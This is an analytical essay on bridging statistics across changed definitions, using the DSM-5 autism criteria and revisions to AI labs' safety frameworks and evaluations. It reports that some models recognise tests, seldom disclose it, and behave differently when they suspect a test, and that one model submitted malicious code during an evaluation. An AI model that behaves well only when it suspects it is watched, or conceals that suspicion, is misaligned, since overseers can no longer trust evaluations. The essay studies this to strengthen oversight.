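| New model | 50% | 96% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.04 |

The new model's misbehaviour rate is 0.4% on the new version of the evaluation. Doubling it, as the older models' ratio implies, gives an estimate of 0.8% on the old version, but the measured rate on that version is 10%. An evaluator relying on the estimate would believe that misbehaviour had nearly disappeared, although the new model behaves exactly like the older ones whenever it doesn't suspect a test.

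More runs won't easily fix this. If the model is suspicious in 96% of runs, only about 40 of every 1,000 show how it behaves when it isn't. If it misbehaves in four of those 40, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 3% to 24%. The 40 runs may also be unusual.

The real effect for Mythos 5.2 is probably smaller than in this example, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes a narrower measure from Anthropic's audit, which looked for signs inside the model that awareness had shaped a substantive choice. The audit found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behaviour. Evaluators would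 need both to correct a bridge for that change.

Evaluators can't rely on models to disclose when they suspect a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. The predecessor's recognition rate was therefore about 6.5 times its disclosure rate. Applying that factor to Opus 4.6 would give a recognition rate of 15% instead of 80%. Someone who tracked only disclosures would have thought that test awareness was declining.

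The same doubt applies to apparent improvements in safety. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. When AISI (2026) replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The lower rate could mean better behaviour, better recognition of the test, or both.

### When to repeat a bridge

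A bridging study should have an expiry date, which evaluators can estimate from how fast the ratio has been changing. The Alzheimer's ratio rose by about 4% a year. If an analyst could tolerate an error of 5%, the 1996 ratio stayed usable for a little over a year. A single bridging study can't show drift, so evaluators should plan a small second one early, even if nothing seems wrong.

They should repeat it sooner in these cases:

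| What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| A category that feeds the new count grows faster or slower than the old count | Recalculate the ratio from the separate counts, or double-score a new sample |
| Someone has corrected the grader, the software or a local rule | Re-score the bridge cases and publish the new ratio with its starting date |
| The figure covers another population, questionnaire, scaffold or number of attempts | Measure a separate ratio |
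| A developer has trained on the old tasks or against the old criteria | Run the new model on both versions, and report leaked and private tasks separately |
| A new model suspects tests more often than the models in the bridge, or much more on one version than on the other | Run it on both versions, and compare the results with its behaviour in ordinary use |

Comparing a model's test results with its behaviour in ordinary use is mostly a job for developers, who can see how people use their models. Hsu and Arnesen have begun tracking that gap directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment and monitoring of models used inside the company alongside its fixed tests.

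### When to declare a break

Some series need a marked break because no ratio can make the old and new counts comparable. Under ICD-8, coders filed Alzheimer's deaths under "senile and presenile dementia", so there is no old count for Alzheimer's disease to multiply. A broader category may still be comparable. An analyst can add presenile dementia to Alzheimer's disease for every year from 1979 to 1998 and get a better series than any single ratio could provide.

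Evaluators should also declare a break when the uncertainty in a converted score is larger than the change they want to report, as it often would be for METR's time horizons. They should do the same when some of the available ratios are above 1, others are below 1, and nobody can tell which one fits the new case.

An AI test also needs a break in its series of results if a new model recognises one version as a test almost every time and the evaluator has no evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't. The evaluator should publish the unconverted results for each version, alongside how often the model suspected it was being tested, and should not join the two series.

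## Carrying thresholds and past decisions over to a new version

When a statistician marks a break in a series, readers know not to compare the figures on either side of it, but people who acted on the old figures must still decide whether their earlier decisions stand. If a school pays for a child's therapy because of an Asperger diagnosis, and the next manual drops that diagnosis, the school has to decide whether the child still qualifies. An AI company faces a similar question when it rewrites a threshold after releasing models under the old one.

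### Autism under DSM-5

DSM-IV-TR had separate diagnoses for autistic disorder, Asperger disorder and a residual category, pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified (PDD-NOS). DSM-5 merged them into autism spectrum disorder and changed the criteria. A person now needs all three listed difficulties with social communication and at least two of four kinds of restricted or repetitive behaviour, such as insistence on sameness.

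The CDC could estimate the effect because its autism monitoring network stores descriptions of children's behaviour as well as their diagnoses. From 2000, the network's staff collected evaluations of eight-year-olds from clinics and schools in selected areas, and clinicians judged whether the behaviour described met the DSM criteria. A child could therefore count as autistic without having been diagnosed.

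Maenner, Rice and colleagues (2014), in *Potential impact of DSM-5 criteria on autism spectrum disorder prevalence estimates*, applied the DSM-5 criteria to the stored records of 6,577 children whom the network had counted in 2006 and 2008. Of these, 5,339 (81%) met the new criteria. They were met by 87% of children with an intellectual disability and 73% of those without one. Another 304 children met only the new criteria, so the total was 14% lower under DSM-5.

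The American Psychiatric Association protected people who already had a diagnosis. Under DSM-5, anyone with a well-established DSM-IV diagnosis of autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder, or pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified automatically qualifies for a diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder.

### Reporting 2014 under both definitions

In the network's report on 2012, Christensen, Baio and colleagues (2016) announced that the network would judge the 2014 records by both editions. They also said in advance that the DSM-5 count should include children with earlier diagnoses, at least for the first few years, because it would otherwise leave out children whom clinics and schools were treating for autism.

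*Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years* (Baio, Wiggins and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. The comparison covers about four fifths of the population in the network's areas, because delays in building the software kept the rest out.

| Definition | Children counted in 2014 | Difference from DSM-IV-TR |
|---|---|---|
| DSM-IV-TR criteria | 4,658 | |
| DSM-5 criteria only | 3,817 | −18% |
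| DSM-5 criteria or a recorded diagnosis | 4,498 | −3% |

Disability Scoop's *Evolving Definition Of Autism Prompts Questions About Prevalence* gives the smaller fall as 4%, because the old count divided by the new one is 1.04.

Of the 4,920 children who met either definition, 4,236 met both, 422 met only the old one and 262 met only the new one. Kappa between the two definitions was 0.85. Two clinicians who applied the same definition to the same records agreed about as well, with a kappa of 0.77 for DSM-IV-TR and 0.84 for DSM-5. But the 0.85 includes the exemption for recorded diagnoses, so it overstates how similar the two sets of criteria are. The 0.85 also covers only children whose records contained some sign of autism. If we include all 263,775 eight-year-olds in the area and assume the others weren't autistic under either definition, kappa rises to 0.92.

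The exemption made less difference where fewer children had an earlier diagnosis. In Colorado, 58% of the children counted under DSM-IV-TR had an earlier autism diagnosis or special education classification, compared with 80% across the network. Colorado also had the largest fall of any site, at 14%. Baio and colleagues report that children with no earlier classification were 47% less likely to meet the new definition than the old one.

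Four-year-olds show the same pattern. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 4 Years* gives a 2014 rate of 17.0 per 1,000 under the old definition and 14.1 under the new one, which is 17% lower. The median age at first diagnosis was 52 months, so many autistic four-year-olds had no existing diagnosis to carry over to the new definition. The new criteria may also fit very young children less well, as some earlier studies suggested.

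### Phasing out the old definition

The network's main figure for 2014, one child in 59, still used DSM-IV-TR. *Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years* (Maenner, Shaw and colleagues, 2020) used DSM-5 for 2016 and reported 18.5 per 1,000, or one in 54. Clinicians at most sites still applied the old criteria to some of the records, and found 2% more cases than with DSM-5. Five sites also had DSM-5 counts for the same areas in both years, so readers could compare the years without the change of manual affecting the trend. The rate rose at three of these sites and stayed about the same at two.

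The network changed its method again for 2018. Instead of having clinicians judge the behaviour in each record, it counted a child if the records contained an autism diagnosis, a special education classification of autism or an ICD code for autism. Maenner, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years*, cite a test of the new definition on older data. The new definition gave about the same rate as the previous one for 2014 and a rate 7% lower for 2016. Of the children who met either definition, 86% met both.

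The published rate rose by 24%, from 18.5 per 1,000 in 2016 to 23.0 in 2018. The new definition is unlikely to have caused this, since it had not raised the rate in either test year. Part of the rise is explained by a change in the sites, as Colorado and North Carolina left the network and Utah and California joined, with California reporting the highest rate. In the nine states that took part in both years, the rate rose by 15%, from 19.0 to 21.8, though some sites in those states covered different counties in the two years.

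### Was the exemption right?

Letting children keep their existing diagnoses under DSM-5 made sense for the children. A new edition of the manual doesn't change a child's needs, and reassessing everyone would have taken clinicians away from children still waiting for a first assessment. Missing evidence in a file is also a poor reason to withdraw a diagnosis. Baio and colleagues point out that professionals may diagnose autism without writing down every behaviour that supports it. Some of the 681 children who were counted only because they had a recorded diagnosis would probably have met the DSM-5 criteria if assessed in person.

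The exemption treats similar children differently. A child diagnosed shortly before DSM-5 came out in May 2013 keeps the diagnosis, while another with the same behaviour who was assessed a few months later might not receive one.

It also postpones part of the break in the statistics. Children born after 2013 can have a diagnosis under the old manual only if their doctors kept using it. If all 681 exempt cases disappeared and nothing else changed, the count would fall by 15%. Spread over eight years, the fall would be about 2% a year, and a reader could easily mistake it for a real decline. Clinicians who learn to describe behaviour in DSM-5's terms would push the count up. Tom Frazier of the charity Autism Speaks told Disability Scoop that the new definition might make it hard to tell whether autism was still becoming more common. Catherine Lord, who helped write the definition, expected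 little effect on the figures.

The network handled this well for 2014 by including the exempt children in the total and also publishing their number separately. It can no longer report them separately under the 2018 definition, because a recorded diagnosis now counts without a check of the child's behaviour against DSM-5.

### Changing thresholds in AI safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) show how revisions have affected what earlier findings mean.

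| Revision | What changed | Effect on earlier findings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically, only more testing | The same finding has a milder consequence |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against theft of a model, excludes more kinds of insider | The standard is easier to meet |
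| Anthropic, February 2026 | A new threshold for automated AI research replaces two older ones | "Not crossed" probably still holds, but "crossed" may not |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The framework drops the "low" and "medium" risk levels | Old ratings at those levels now mean only "below High" |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a new one, which a model crosses if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model that can't do an entry-level researcher's job is unlikely to double the pace of the whole field, so the finding for Opus 4.6 probably carries over.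 If the model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have needed a new assessment to tell whether it also crossed the new one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all the company's publicly deployed models, including older ones, and discusses whether they cross the current thresholds. The report must also review some past decisions, such as changes in safeguards and missed safety goals. But the policy doesn't require a list showing each model's old finding next to its new one, which an outsider would need to follow a model across the revision.

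The new threshold has changed twice. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant a doubling in the progress of AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. In July, it addressed a harder case, in which AI tools only offset a slowdown that would otherwise have halved the pace of progress. Progress would be twice as fast as without the tools, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided this would not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. The reasoning is sensible, but a reader of the February wording could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

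### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its close competitors have strong safety measures.

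Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its models had come close to some thresholds without clearly passing them. In biology, for example, they passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, some safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers. Anthropic says it could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

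The policy also argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Critics reply that this was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic committed to pausing without any condition about what competitors did. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, treats the revision as a matter of trust and examines how far Anthropic broke its promises. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms that the company dropped its commitment to pause but stresses that it did not lower any existing safeguards.

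The thresholds' ambiguity is a good reason to change how Anthropic measures capabilities, but it doesn't explain why the commitment to pause had to become conditional. The case for that change rests on the argument about competition. Announcing both changes in one document makes it harder to judge each on its merits.

The change log doesn't help much in tracing old commitments into version 3.0. Anthropic's website has marked-up comparisons for several small revisions, including versions 3.1 to 3.3, but lists none for 3.0. The log calls that version "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might be unreadable, but a table could show whether Anthropic had kept, changed or dropped each old commitment.

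### Should approved models be exempt?

The case for exempting autistic children from new criteria doesn't transfer well to AI models. The exemption protects children who would otherwise lose help. An exemption for an approved AI model benefits the company and its customers, while other people bear much of the risk if the new test has found a real danger. Retesting a model is also much easier than reassessing thousands of children.

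There are still reasons to keep using a model that was approved under the old version. Hospitals and businesses may depend on it, and withdrawing it suddenly could itself do harm. A year of monitored use may also be better evidence of safety than a new test that nobody has checked. But this evidence is weak for rare catastrophes, and an old model can become more dangerous when someone gives it better tools.

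Therefore, only a temporary exemption is defensible. The company could keep the model running for, say, 60 days while it applies the new test, unless the revision responds to an urgent danger. If the model fails, the company should add safeguards or withdraw it. Successor models should get no exemption, even if they share most of the original model's training. If a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, it should keep its stricter safeguards until someone outside the company has checked the change.

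Suppose a company approves models that deceive the user in at most 5% of runs, and a revised test produces 1.4 times as many cases on average. The equivalent limit on the revised test is 7%. If the ratio for a new model could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.7, the equivalent limit is between 5.5% and 8.5%. A model that scores 4% on the revised test passes and one that scores 10% fails, but one that scores 7% could be above or below the limit, so the evaluator should run it on the old version too. If the company wants a stricter or looser limit than before, it should announce that as a separate decision.

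### Revising a standard after failing it

Companies have a motive to rewrite a rule that blocks a release. In 2024, Anthropic reported four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some of the specified tasks, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed one set of tests to establish the required safety margin. For the missing techniques, it promised to track such gaps. In the other three cases, it changed the policy, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six because frequent testing had left too little time for better testing. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the problems, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it was impractical or merely because it was inconvenient.

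The timing of the May 2025 revision raises the same question. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect. It argued that the relevant dangers didn't depend much on theft by insiders. That may be true, but the argument would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

OpenAI's recent experience is more reassuring. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than High. Eleven days later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework. OpenAI could have used the rewrite to raise the threshold above Astra's capabilities,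 but it quoted the same Critical threshold in a later update on Astra, and its *Safety overview* (2026) states that the released model, GPT-6 Astra, meets it.

The action a company must take after a model crosses a threshold can matter more than the threshold's wording. OpenAI's 2023 framework ruled out releasing any model with more than medium risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the 2025 version, OpenAI might release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Comparing only the definitions of High and Critical would miss this change.

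Revising a test after a model fails it gives an unsafe model more chances to pass by luck, even if everyone is honest. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck. If the company replaces the test after each failure with an equally strict one, and the errors are independent, the chance of passing at least one rises to 19% after one replacement and 27% after two. Requiring the model to pass both the old and the new version lowers the chance to 1%. But a safe model that passes each version 90% of the time would pass both only 81% of the time, so the rule also delays some safe models.

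### Safeguards for a revision

The CDC's network decided how to treat old diagnoses before it had the 2014 results. An AI company should likewise publish the new criteria, the pass mark and its plan for older models before it tests the next model. If it already has results, it should disclose them with the revision.

The network published a full comparison of results under both versions for one surveillance year and a partial one for the next. AI companies release models too often to do this for that long, but they could report both versions for six months or two major releases, whichever takes longer. The period needs a fixed end, because running an old test costs money and its questions eventually leak. When OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra in September, it similarly kept the original results in the system card, added a dated note and put the model's results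 on the new versions in an appendix.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report if it covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their comments. But changes to the policy itself don't require outside review. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. An outside reviewer should also examine any change that would turn a failed result into a pass.

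A serious objection to all this is that a flawed test should be replaced at once. If a model can pass by exploiting a bug, continuing to use the test gives false reassurance, and publishing the old score next to the new one makes the old score seem more credible than it is. Anthropic made a related point in 2024, when it stopped specifying its tests in advance. It said that its most accurate tests changed so often that asking the board to approve each one was impractical, and that a fixed test could miss new risks.

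The objection is right about flaws that make a test too easy. The company should stop relying on such a test the same day and publish the reason. If the flaw makes the test too hard, so that fixing it would clear a model that has failed, the company should wait for an outsider to confirm the flaw. This will sometimes delay a harmless model, but a deadline of 30 days, the time Anthropic gives outside reviewers for a Risk Report, would limit the delay. In either case the company should keep the old results, marked as faulty, so that others can check how much the flaw mattered.

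### A reporting template

A publisher can put the essential information about a revision in six lines. The table shows these lines for the network's change to DSM-5 and for an invented AI deception test.

| Item | Autism monitoring | Invented AI deception test |
|---|---|---|
| Version | DSM-5 definition, main series from 2016 | Version 3.0.0, announced 60 days before first use |
| Change log | Three diagnoses merged, new behavioural criteria, recorded diagnoses accepted | Important omissions count as deception, new scenarios, new grader |
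| Overlap results | 2014 records: 4,236 children met both definitions, 422 only the old, 262 only the new | Nine models run on both versions, with results for each model |
| Conversion and its error | New count is 0.97 times the old (95% interval 0.95 to 0.98), but 0.86 to 1.05 at individual sites | New rate is 1.4 times the old, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 1.7 for another model |
| Break mark | Between 2014 and 2016, and again before 2018 | Between versions 2 and 3, with no line joining the two series |
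| Status of past decisions | Earlier diagnoses remain valid, and 681 children in the 2014 count qualify only through a recorded diagnosis | Seven approved models pass version 3. Two fail and now have stricter safeguards. One retired model has only its version 2 approval |
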